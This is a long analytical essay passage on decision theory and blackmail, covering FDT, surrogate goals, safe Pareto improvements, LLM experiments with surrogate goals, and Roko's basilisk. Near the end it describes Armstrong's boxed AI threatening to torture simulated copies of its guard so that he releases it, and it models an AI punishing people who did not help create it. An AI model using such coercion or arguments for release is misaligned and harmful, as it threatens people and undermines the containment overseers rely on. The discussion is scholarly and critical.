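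On receiving the message, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while if it refuses, it loses $150 million. It pays, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay. Including losses from the scandal, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average and one that refuses loses $0.6 million. The researcher has no punishment policy and isn't bluffing either, because everything he wrote is true.

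### Payers, refusers and mistakes

With a perfect predictor, the mechanical blackmailer's program never publishes anything. Payers receive the letter and stop the program by paying, and refusers never receive a letter. Someone who counted only publications would therefore miss that each payer loses $1,000.

Now suppose that the blackmailer mispredicts a fraction e of her targets, whichever policy they have. A payer escapes the letter with probability e, and so loses $1,000 × (1 − e) on average. A refuser receives a letter by mistake with probability e, and so loses $1,000,000 × e on average. Refusing is the better policy when

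e < c/(c + L)

With these stakes, that means an error rate below 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1 per cent.

| Error rate | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Publications per million payers | Publications per million refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $999.90 | $100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.05% | $999.50 | $500 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.1% | $999 | $1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

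The blackmailer punishes only refusers, and only when it has misjudged them, so someone who wants to be certain of avoiding punishment should pay. Refusing has the lower expected loss here as long as fewer than one refuser in 1,001 is punished.

Yudkowsky and Soares used a slightly different error, in which the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer but never the reverse. At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so their FDT agent refuses. They say it would pay at an error rate of 0.011 per cent, but at that rate a refuser loses only $110 on average, so the agent should still refuse. They presumably meant 0.11 per cent, at which a refuser loses $1,100 on average.

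FDT therefore does not recommend refusing all blackmail. The error rate below which it recommends refusing depends on how large the demand is compared with the punishment. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the case, a researcher demands $100 million to deactivate a computer virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each, and refusing is the better policy at any error rate below 40 per cent. If the demand were only $1 and the punishment still cost $1,000,000, refusing would be better only at error rates below about one in a million.

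A careless blackmailer can still profit if almost everyone pays. Suppose her error rate is 5 per cent and 99 people in 100 would pay. For every hundred people she considers, she collects about $94,000 and loses about $50,000 on average through programs started against refusers. A refuser loses $50,000 on average, while a payer loses $950. But if more than about 2 people in 100 refused, she would lose more than she collected and should stop sending letters to anybody, so each refuser helps protect everyone else, including the payers.

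All of this assumes that she really starts the program. If she only pretended to have started it, a refusal wouldn't hurt her, so she could send the letter to everyone without predicting who would pay. People who couldn't tell that she was bluffing might pay her, and those who refused would lose nothing. A reputation for refusing therefore deters only blackmailers who would be hurt by a refusal. Even among those, it doesn't deter one who starts the program without predicting what the target will do, as an agent in a commitment race might.

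### Committing too late

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code can escape ordinary mechanical blackmail by committing to refuse before the blackmailer examines it. The commitment causes her to predict a refusal. Soares and Fallenstein devised a variant, retro blackmail, in which this doesn't work.

The researcher with the virus now has a copy of the AI's original source code. The AI knows this and can rewrite itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. He takes that into account when predicting whether it will refuse. An AI of the kind that commits to refusing would clearly do best, because he could work out from the original code that it would make this commitment, and he would leave it alone.

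A CDT agent declines to commit. The researcher's prediction depends on what an AI running the original code would do, which the agent regards as beyond its control. If such an AI would commit to refusing, he won't deploy the virus, and the agent gains nothing by committing too. If such an AI would not commit, he will deploy the virus, and an agent bound to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. According to CDT, committing can therefore only hurt. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the commitment in it.

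The reasoning fails because the AI that the researcher imagines considers the same question in the same way. It declines to commit for the same reasons, so he deploys the virus. Acting sooner would not help a CDT agent, because the researcher reads its original code, and nothing the agent does can change what that code was.

Soares and Fallenstein propose two changes to CDT. First, the agent should choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, without taking into account what it has observed. This change alone makes it refuse in the ordinary case. To refuse retro blackmail, it must also treat its choice as the choice of every copy or prediction of its decision procedure. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) combines both ideas, but in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory formal account of the second.

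Pruss (2015) noted in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* that a policy of refusing may not be enough, because an agent that can adopt a policy can also drop it when the letter comes. He imagined an agent that can make outcomes worse for itself but never better, for example by building a robot that will zap it if it pays a blackmailer. In the mechanical case, a zap as bad as losing more than $999,000 would make refusing better than paying. The agent could still make itself give in by attaching an even worse penalty to refusing, but this would only add to its losses. The robot works like the bond that Schelling's threatener would forfeit by backing down, except that the target posts it. In retro blackmail, a CDT agent would have no more reason to build the robot than to rewrite its code.

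### Is it rational to refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's article for a journal that rejected it, and in 2018 he published his objections to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who has done something that would ruin them if it became public, and who can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and the target is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay. FDT tells them to refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that for this person "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

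The two sides agree about who loses what. In the table above, at an error rate of 0.05 per cent, 500 of every million refusers receive the letter and lose $1,000,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares count all million refusers, who on average lose half as much as the payers. Schwarz considers the 500, each of whom would have been $999,000 better off paying. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

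Some defenders of FDT say the 500 hardly count. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn discusses a version with an error rate of one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Being nearly certain to lose $1 is much worse than that tiny chance of losing $1,000,000. This is a good reason to become a refuser before any letter comes. It's less clear why someone who already has the letter should refuse, though Heighn answers that the decision is first made in the blackmailer's head.

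The LessWrong user dxu took that idea further by suggesting that the person reading the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the target. If so, refusing would keep the letter from ever reaching the real target. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and can do nothing to make himself hypothetical. The suggestion has some force if the blackmailer predicts people by running detailed simulations of them, because a simulated target might have the same experience of reading the letter. But if she relies on their reputations, the reader can't be a simulated target because she hasn't simulated anyone.

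Schwarz also thinks a target can refuse without following FDT. A target proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knew this would not blackmail them. In the mechanical case, the target would have to value not giving in at more than $999,000. Such a target has the same kind of disposition as the vengeful leader in the debate on nuclear retaliation, and evolution may well have given people something similar.

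In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that is certain what each of its options would bring should choose the best one. His example is more extreme than blackmail. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A note from a long-dead predictor explains that she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe.

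CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, since people who would do that almost always find the box empty and save $100. The formula for blackmail gives the same answer as FDT unless avoiding the fire is worth more than about $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation worse than any that CDT or EDT makes.

The AI researcher Abram Demski replied that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that applied before the agent saw anything. By those probabilities, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take the left-hand box does better. Demski compared complaining about the bomb to losing a bet at such odds and then calling the bet foolish. He thought anyone posing a decision problem should also specify how agents come to face it.

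MacAskill had objected to this standard by arguing that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has tasted both and prefers hummus, should order hummus despite their earlier expectation. Demski answered that even by the earlier probabilities, the best policy is to order whichever sandwich turns out to taste better. His standard usually allows an agent to use what it has learned. Its recommendations are unusual only when someone else has acted on a prediction of how the agent would respond to that information, as the blackmailer does.

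The gambler comparison does not quite settle the matter, because a target holding the letter can still pay, while a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a blog post sympathetic to FDT, argues that people who want to refuse once the letter has arrived need an unusual view of reality. They might believe that other branches of the world exist where their refusal prevents the blackmail, that refusing makes the present situation impossible, or that they are an abstract computation and not just the person holding the letter. The post adds that everyone can agree on refusing if there is time to commit beforehand, so the dispute is only about targets who had no chance to, such as an AI blackmailed as soon as it is switched on. It quotes Soares as accepting "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" as a valid objection to his view, but not the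 objection that it violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

MacAskill preferred to judge people and acts separately. Under CDT, it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail even though each refusal is a mistake. Lewis said much the same about retaliating after a nuclear attack. The cases are closely related because the program also ruins the blackmailer when a target refuses, so a policy of refusal is a threat against her. The threat works if she believes it, and carrying it out costs the target $999,000 more than backing down. Someone who approves of a policy of retaliation but not of retaliating should also approve of a policy of refusing blackmail but not of refusing once the letter has arrived.

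MacAskill separately objects that a predictor need not run or imitate anyone's decision procedure. In his example, she might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. If a blackmailer writes to everyone in a town whose residents usually pay, a lone refuser there will get a letter anyway. FDT ignores mere statistical associations, so it would presumably recommend that the refuser pay, as CDT does. Even for those who accept FDT, then, refusing protects a target only if a different policy would have changed the blackmailer's forecast.

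### Telling blackmail from trade

An agent that turned down every demand would also miss out on trade, so people often suggest refusing blackmail and accepting trade. To follow that rule, the agent must be able to tell the two apart.

One proposal compares the target's options with a default, which is what would have happened if the other party had left the target alone. If every option is worse than the default, the demand is blackmail, and if at least one is better, it is trade. By this test the mechanical blackmailer's letter is clearly blackmail, because without her the target would have lost nothing. Other cases are less clear. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* describes a negotiator who says he isn't threatening anyone, but needs a concession to hold back his crazy president. He is trying to make an attack look like the default. Another example in the post has two people trading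 water for food who will both die if they can't agree. If death is the default, even the most lopsided deal counts as trade, although neither person would let that default happen.

The default could instead be what the other party would do if no deal were possible. A neighbour who plays loud music because he enjoys it, and offers to stop for $50, is trading. If he plays it only to get the $50, he is extorting money. This test works well when motives are simple and known. But suppose a dealer hears that a factory needs a rare spare part, buys the last one, and offers it to the factory at three times the price. He would not have bought it if he couldn't sell it to the factory, so by this test he is an extortionist, although most people would call him a sharp trader.

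Another proposal defines blackmail as threatening to do something that is worse for the threatener than walking away, in order to influence the target. The baron fits this definition because he loses 100 by revealing the affair. A photographer who catches an adulterous couple on camera and asks them for money doesn't fit it if a newspaper would buy the pictures. The definition also includes people who resist unfair treatment. In the ultimatum game, someone who rejects $4 out of $10 to discourage unfair offers gives up $4 to influence others, and so would count as a blackmailer.

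Under the proposal closest to decision theory, a demand is extortion if the target would do better by being known to refuse it, and trade if the target would do better by being known to accept. This explains why the distinction matters, but as a rule for making decisions it is circular, because the target must already know which policy is better. It also makes the label depend on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. If she mispredicts 1 per cent of her targets, payers lose $990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. It is then better to be known as a payer, so her letter counts as trade.

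A target might not need a definition of blackmail if it can work out the best policy for each kind of demand separately. If it does rely on a definition, a blackmailer who knows that definition can try to make a threat that falls outside it. For example, if the couple refuse only threats that the threatener would lose by carrying out, the photographer could get a firm offer from a newspaper before he approaches them, so that he wouldn't lose by selling the photographs.

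## Surrogate goals: keeping a threat's force while removing the harm

Some threateners will misjudge a target, however carefully it decides which demands to refuse. The mechanical blackmailer ruins people she wrongly expected to pay, and agents in a commitment race may bind themselves to a threat before they know who will give in. These threateners end up doing harm that they threatened only to persuade.

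Surrogate goals are meant to remove that harm without making the target harder to threaten. The target comes to care about something harmless as much as about what it really values, in the hope that threateners will aim at that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested this in unpublished work at the centre in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

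In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined a woman who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so anyone able to kill her can demand her money. She changes her own values so that she cares intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive. Such spheres are otherwise very rare, so the new goal does not interfere with the rest of her life. Baumann thought people would struggle to change their values like this, but designers could give an AI a surrogate goal from the start.

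### A hundred warehouses

Suppose 100 companies let AIs negotiate for them. A rival threatens to wreck each company's warehouse unless its AI hands over 10. Wrecking a warehouse would cost the company 100 and the rival 30, so b and c are 10, L is 100 and k is 30. Eighty of the AIs pay. The other 20 think the threat is a bluff and refuse, and the rival wrecks their companies' warehouses.

Now suppose each company had first given its AI a surrogate goal. The AI treats the creation of a platinum sphere as a loss of 100, and a sphere costs the rival 30 to make. If the rival threatens to make spheres, the AIs weigh the same amounts with the same doubts, so 80 pay and 20 refuse, as before.

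| | Rival threatens warehouses | Rival threatens to make spheres |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that pay | 80 | 80 |
| Threats the rival carries out | 20 | 20 |
| Rival's total gain | 200 | 200 |
| Companies' loss from paying | 800 | 800 |
| Companies' loss from punishment | 2,000 | 0 |

The surrogate goal does nothing about the 800 that the companies hand over. Baumann accepted this and suggested combining surrogate goals with other defences against extortion.

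If spheres and warehouse attacks cost the rival the same, it has no reason to prefer threatening spheres. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, proposes giving it a small reason. If the AIs respond to the threat of a sphere that costs the rival 29 as they would to the threat of an attack that costs it 30, the rival earns 220 by threatening spheres and 200 by threatening warehouses. DiGiovanni calls such an AI "concession-equivalent" because it is as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to an equally credible harmful one that costs the threatener slightly more.

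The scheme works only if the rival believes that the AIs dislike spheres, the rival does at least as well by threatening them with spheres as with the original threat, and the AIs give in just as often as before.

If all 100 companies only pretended that their AIs cared about the spheres and the rival believed them, it would make 100 spheres at a cost of 3,000, collect nothing, and go back to threatening warehouses. If the rival saw through the pretence, it would never have stopped threatening warehouses. A real surrogate goal that the rival doesn't believe in is less dangerous, because the AI still responds to threats against the warehouse as it always did. Baumann noted that a target which already has the new goal would like to keep it secret, since telling people invites threats, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. A threatener that could simulate the AI faithfully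 could check for itself whether the AI has the surrogate goal.

The cost of a sphere also has to be about right. If a sphere cost 40, the rival would earn nothing by threatening spheres and would go back to threatening warehouses. If it cost 10, the rival would earn 600, and threats would be profitable whenever more than half of the targets paid, instead of more than three-quarters, so companies that nobody had bothered to threaten would start receiving demands. Baumann therefore wanted surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. He also warned that if a surrogate goal left threateners worse off, they might punish anyone who adopted it. They would direct the punishment at what the target originally valued, because the punishment has to deter the target before its values change.

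Neutrality is hard to achieve when threateners know more about their own costs than the target does. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled a threatener who privately knows what carrying out each threat would cost, for instance in reputation. Suppose that carrying out a threat against a sphere costs half of all rivals 25 and the other half 35, while attacking a warehouse costs them all 30. The second half will keep threatening warehouses. To get them to switch, the companies would have to choose a sphere that lowers the cost by more than 5 for every rival. The first half would then earn over 400, at least twice what they could get by threatening warehouses.

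### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised surrogate goals to changes that are Pareto improvements regardless of how the parties would have bargained.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert that lies between them. Each sends a representative who can demand the desert or give way. Both countries raise armies, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. The payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are these:

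| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland gives way | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could agree to send their leaders without armies. If both leaders then demanded the desert, there would be no war and each country would get 1. But representatives who knew this would have less reason to give way. So the countries also instruct them to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were worth −3. The representatives face the same table as before and should make the same choices, but a clash no longer does damage. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise an armed country could take advantage of an unarmed one.

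Neither country has to predict what the representatives will do. If they would have clashed, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, nothing changes. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The agreement then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

This reasoning assumes that representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions mild. The second corresponds to the requirement that the companies' AIs give in as often as before.

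Safe Pareto improvements can leave everyone's goals unchanged. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes programs that bargain as they otherwise would and, if they clash, switch to an outcome that is better for both. For example, two AIs could agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

The substitute doesn't have to be harmless. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers players who first commit to the actions and payments that will follow from each combination of symbolic moves, and then choose those moves. In one example, a version of Chicken, two players each dare or swerve, and each loses 9 if both dare. Their agreement halves every payoff and then adds 2.5. This keeps both players' incentives in the same proportions,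 but each now loses only 2 if both dare. In randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players made such improvements considerably more common and larger.

### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless counterpart. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, at a stated cost to itself. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model decides whether to give in.

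The aim was for each model to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before it had a surrogate goal. The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, taught the model to answer both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step method asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into the ordinary one, and then had it answer the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
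- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

If a model's input shows that a threat is a surrogate, and so that nobody will really be hurt, the model may be less likely to give in. The three-step method addresses this by using separate conversations, so that the model making the decision receives only the ordinary threat.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and estimated the average squared difference between the two rates of giving in. A steady gap of about 3 percentage points would give a score of 0.001. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was slightly worse, and the simple prompt was much worse.

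They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning although nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal should make no difference there, but all the methods changed the models' behaviour to some extent:

| Method | Approximate change in the chance of acting to save the money |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with the model reasoning first | Just over 5 points |
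| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, while the simple prompt substantially lowered some models' scores. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method overall. With GPT-3.5, however, it produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to translate threats.

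Some models tended to refuse every threat, which would have made matching their behaviour trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers adjusted the prompts to correct both tendencies before the test, so the experiments show that a model can carry over its response from one threat to another, but not that the response was wise.

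The scenarios were also simpler than most real disputes. Each had an obvious harmless substitute for the threat and only two possible answers. The target of a smear campaign could run advertisements of its own, but the researchers point out that the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024. No experiment had a threatener choose which threat to make, so the experiments tested whether the target would respond to the substitute but not whether threateners would switch to it.

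### Force without suffering

Unlike Bentham's dummy, a surrogate goal deceives nobody. The rival in the example has a real punishment policy and carries it out 20 times. The AIs that pay are right about what would have happened if they had refused. In the inequality c < L × (r − s), L is the loss the target weighs when choosing, and nobody else has to suffer that loss for the threat to work. But if an AI ignores spheres because they do no damage, L is zero for spheres and the rival goes back to threatening warehouses.

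How much harm a surrogate goal removes depends on whose values we use to measure it. After her change of values, the woman in Baumann's example minds the sphere being made as much as she once minded dying, so by her new values she has gained nothing. The benefit is clearer for a company that cares about its warehouse and gives the goal of preventing spheres to an AI, though some of the harm may have moved to the AI if it can suffer.

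### Objections

Surrogate goals are unlikely to deflect a threatener who wants the original harm for its own sake. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the threatener has no other interest in doing what it threatens. But suppose the rival gains 50 in new business from each warehouse it wrecks, leaving it 20 better off after the cost of 30. Threatening the 100 warehouses would then earn it 1,200, against 200 for threatening spheres. Someone who hates the company might also choose to threaten the warehouses. Such threateners have a motive to wreck the warehouses even of companies that pay, which is a different problem from threats that go wrong.

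Even a threatener who only wants money might threaten the warehouse and a sphere together to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the target mind larger spheres more, so that the threatener can threaten a bigger sphere instead. Threats that affect several people are harder to deflect. A threat to kill someone also puts pressure on her relatives, but if each of them has chosen a different surrogate goal, no single sphere will put pressure on all of them.

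Yudkowsky, who had independently considered a similar idea, objected that the new values would not be stable. An agent that cares about platinum spheres has a reason to protect this new value with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about the spheres so that nobody can use them against it. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its new values. An agent following updateless decision theory might not need to change its values, because it could adopt a policy of responding to threats about spheres as if it cared about them.

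A company that no longer fears for its warehouse may also instruct its AI to bargain harder, much as insured people may take more risks. Its rival would then be worse off and have no reason to accept the substitute. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring each side to demand what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. A stricter version requires each side to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other would refuse. Suppose one side demands 60 per cent whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known the other would refuse. It meets the first requirement but fails the second.

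Timing may matter for the same reason. If the company sets its demands after giving its AI a surrogate goal, it can leave the decision to an AI that cares about what happens when bargaining fails. If the company commits earlier, as in a commitment race, it may lose that option. Two sides might also agree that a safe Pareto improvement would help but insist on different ones, which would create a new dispute.

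Oesterheld has pointed out that showing surrogate goals are better than ordinary bargaining does not show that they are better than every alternative. The 100 companies still lose 800 together, but might lose nothing if they were reliably known to refuse. Baumann suggested adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher defences, so that any retaliation would fall on the harmless target. But a rival has little reason to start threatening spheres if it expects the companies to stop paying as soon as their warehouses are safe.

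## Roko's scenario worked through: when belief is enough and when punishment would pay

The rival in the warehouse example wrecks the property of every company that refuses to pay. Roko's AI would have a reason to be equally strict only if this brought it more help. A simple model, which does not come from the literature, shows how much more it would need.

Suppose the AI follows a logical decision theory, so that it counts the effect of its policy on people who predicted that policy long ago. Someone who has heard of the AI helps it with probability q1 if its policy is to punish everyone who refuses, and with probability q0 if it has no such policy. As before, the AI gains b from each person who helps and loses k with each punishment. With the policy, it gets q1 × b − (1 − q1) × k per person on average. Without the policy, it gets q0 × b. Punishing therefore pays only if

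(q1 − q0) × b > (1 − q1) × k

The left-hand side is the value of the extra help the policy brings in, and the right-hand side is what the AI loses by punishing the people who refuse anyway. People who would help out of fear whether or not the AI adopts the policy count equally towards q1 and q0, so they give the AI no reason to punish anyone.

The difference q1 − q0 measures tracking by its effect on what people do. It is zero if nobody can tell which policy the AI has, or if everyone can tell but nobody would ever give in.

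### From no tracking to perfect tracking

Let b = 100 and k = 1, and suppose that 30 per cent of people help whether or not the AI has a policy of punishing those who don't. The AI gets an average of 30 per person without the policy and 29.3 with it, because punishing the other 70 per cent lowers the average by 0.7 and brings no benefit. A smaller k would reduce this loss but never turn it into a gain. The AI uses no resources to create the fear, which comes from forum posts, magazine articles and readers' imaginations.

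At the other extreme, everyone helps if the AI has the policy and nobody helps if it doesn't, so q1 is 1 and q0 is 0. The policy then earns the AI 100 per person, and the AI punishes nobody because nobody refuses. Alice and the countess were in this position, because each could read the other party's code and preferred paying to being punished.

For the AI to have both a motive and victims, some people must respond to its real policy and others must refuse in spite of it. Suppose that 30 per cent of people help an AI that punishes, and slightly fewer help one that does not. The results for a million people are these:

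| | q0 = 0.29 | q0 = 0.295 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would help anyway | 290,000 | 295,000 |
| People who help because of the policy | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| People punished | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Value of the extra help, per person | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cost of punishing, per person | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Does punishing pay? | Yes | No |

When q0 is 0.29, the AI does better by punishing, although it tortures 700,000 people, 70 for every person whose behaviour the policy changes. Belief alone accounts for about 97 per cent of the help it receives, and it punishes to gain the remaining 3 per cent or so.

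### If torture is cheap

This example contains the best reply available to someone who thinks the basilisk works. One percentage point of tracking was enough because a punishment cost the AI only a hundredth of what a helper was worth. An AI with a whole planet's computing power might be able to torture a simulated person for far less. Keeping b at 100 and q1 at 0.30, the AI breaks even at these costs:

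| Tracking (q1 − q0) | Highest k at which punishing doesn't lose money | People punished for each person influenced |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 43 | 2.3 |
| 1 percentage point | 1.4 | 70 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.14 | 700 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 0.0014 | 70,000 |
| None | 0 | No one is influenced |

Yudkowsky's point that nobody knows enough about such an AI to be blackmailed by it does not fully answer this reply. A believer in the basilisk can agree that people predict superintelligent AIs very badly, and claim only that their predictions are barely better than chance.

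Even that is a strong claim. It requires a person alive today to be a little more likely to help if the AI will eventually punish refusers than if it won't. Among the Americans Kleck and colleagues surveyed, beliefs about punishment barely tracked the punishments that courts in their own counties were already handing out. Roko's AI has not punished anyone yet, and nothing it does later can send a signal back to the present.

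The believer may answer that predicting the AI doesn't require a detailed model of it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a program far stronger than any human will usually give up a pawn before a queen. Similarly, a person can predict that an AI with almost any goal will want to exist, and the argument for punishing people who didn't help is short enough for a person to follow.

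But the short argument shows only that the AI will punish refusers if doing so makes people more likely to help. Whether it does depends on how well people can predict the AI, which is the point in dispute. A reader who is convinced by the argument that the AI would punish will be convinced whether or not the AI actually would, so the argument raises q1 and q0 together. The AI can follow the same reasoning, see that readers would have been just as frightened even if it never punished anyone, and leave them alone.

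A correlation between people's help and the AI's punishment would not help the believer either. Perhaps a fearful society is more generous to AI projects and also more likely to build a cruel AI. People would then help more often in worlds where the AI punishes refusers, but the AI's decision would not be the reason. A logical decision theory ignores this kind of correlation, as it ignores nationality in MacAskill's example of the Scots and English.

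A low k for torture also fits badly with Roko's benevolent AI, which would include the victim's suffering in k. With b = 100 and q1 = 0.30, the AI cannot gain by punishing once k is above 43, however well people predict it, since at most 30 per cent of them can be helping because of the policy.

Roko could answer that b is enormous too. At 150,000 deaths a day, a donor who brought the AI forward by one minute would save about 104 lives. But with tracking at one percentage point, the AI breaks even only if it considers torturing one person about as bad as letting 1.5 people die. Torture lasting for ages would surely be worse than that.

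An AI that cared nothing for people could leave suffering out of k. But a donor would have much less reason to help it, since an indifferent superintelligence might kill everyone. SIAI's donors were giving money to prevent such an AI, so for them c would include whatever they expected everyone to lose if it arrived.

People who are known to refuse blackmail also make the policy less worthwhile for the AI. Suppose half of each group in the example resolves never to give in. Then q1 falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and q0 from 0.29 to 0.145. The AI now gains 0.5 per person from the extra help and loses 0.85 from the punishments, so it should drop the policy, which also protects the people who would have given in. If the AI can identify the committed refusers, it will exempt them and keep threatening everyone else, so the refusers will still be safe but will no longer protect others.

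### People who build the punisher themselves

The builders of Roko's AI could commit it in advance by writing the punishment into its code. Donors could then learn about the policy in the ordinary way, by reading the builders' announcements or the code itself.

If the builders instructed the AI to torture anyone who hadn't contributed, the basilisk would be an ordinary threat made by people. They might want donors to believe the threat while the project was short of money. Once the AI was finished, they would have no further use for the instruction and would do better to delete it quietly, unless they had made it difficult to remove. A donor who thought this through would suspect a bluff.

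People might have a stronger reason to build such an AI if they fear that others will build it. Imagine 100 engineers, of whom at least 60 must work together to build an AI that punishes everyone who stayed out of the project. An engineer who expects 60 or more of the others to join should join too, as long as the work is less bad for her than the punishment. If she expects fewer than 60 to join, she should stay at home, because without her the project will fail and nobody will be punished. They would all be better off if they all stayed at home. But if each engineer expects the others to join, they will all join out of fear, and the AI will be built as they expected.

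Nothing in this story is acausal, since the engineers are predicting one another and the AI only has to look up who worked on it. The weak point is that the engineers must all come to expect this particular project, with a strange and menacing design that none of them wants, when they could just as well coordinate on building a harmless AI or nothing. RationalWiki quotes Yudkowsky as responding that if he had expected some design to torture people who hadn't helped it exist, "then I would just build a different AI instead".

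That leaves a small group, or one powerful person, who wants the punishment. Such builders would make the danger real, but paying them might not make their targets safe. They might keep raising their demands or enjoy being cruel, which would increase s along with r. The targets might also find it cheaper to stop the project than to fund it.

The builders' instruction would have to survive the AI's later development too. Many people at SIAI expected humans to write only a "seed" AI, which would then repeatedly improve itself. The novelist Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, pointed out that people alive today would have only a very indirect role in creating the final AI. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for her lack of foresight. If he is right, an ordinary person's help is worth very little to the final AI, so b is small.

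### Whether the reader is already a copy

Another argument, aimed even at people who don't care what happens to simulated copies of themselves, is that they may already be copies. According to RationalWiki, Armstrong introduced it in February 2010, five months before Roko's post, and Roko did not use it.

In Armstrong's version, an AI locked in a box wants its guard to let it out. It tells him that it will run several million copies of him, each having this same conversation, and torture every copy that refuses. The guard cannot tell from his own experience whether he is the man outside the box or one of the copies inside.

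The argument makes Roko's threat more personal. It also avoids the objection that the punishment comes too late, because a copy that refuses can itself still be punished. A copy that follows CDT would have a reason to obey if it believed the AI.

How worried the reader should be depends partly on how one counts copies. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI will run a million copies of the reader thinking about that AI. One method multiplies the chance that the AI will exist by the chance that the reader is a copy if it does, which gives close to 1 in 1,000. Another gives more weight to a possible world the more people it contains in exactly the reader's situation, which makes the reader about 99.9 per cent likely to be a copy. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, but someone who accepts the second can be very worried about the AI even if they started out thinking it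 would probably never exist.

But predicting a choice doesn't require punishing the copy afterwards. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the player, it can stop as soon as the simulated player has chosen, without handing over a simulated million dollars. Likewise, Roko's AI has its prediction once the copy decides whether to help. Torturing the copy after that would lower the AI's payoff by k and give it no new information.

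The copy's obedience doesn't itself benefit the AI, because the copy can donate only simulated money. The AI gains only if the original person donated real money in the past because they wondered whether they were a copy. That person would have wondered the same thing even if the AI tortured no copies. The argument may therefore increase the r and L that people have in mind, but it doesn't increase q1 − q0. Armstrong's boxed AI is in a better position because its guard is alive and listening to it, and might be able to check what the AI is running.

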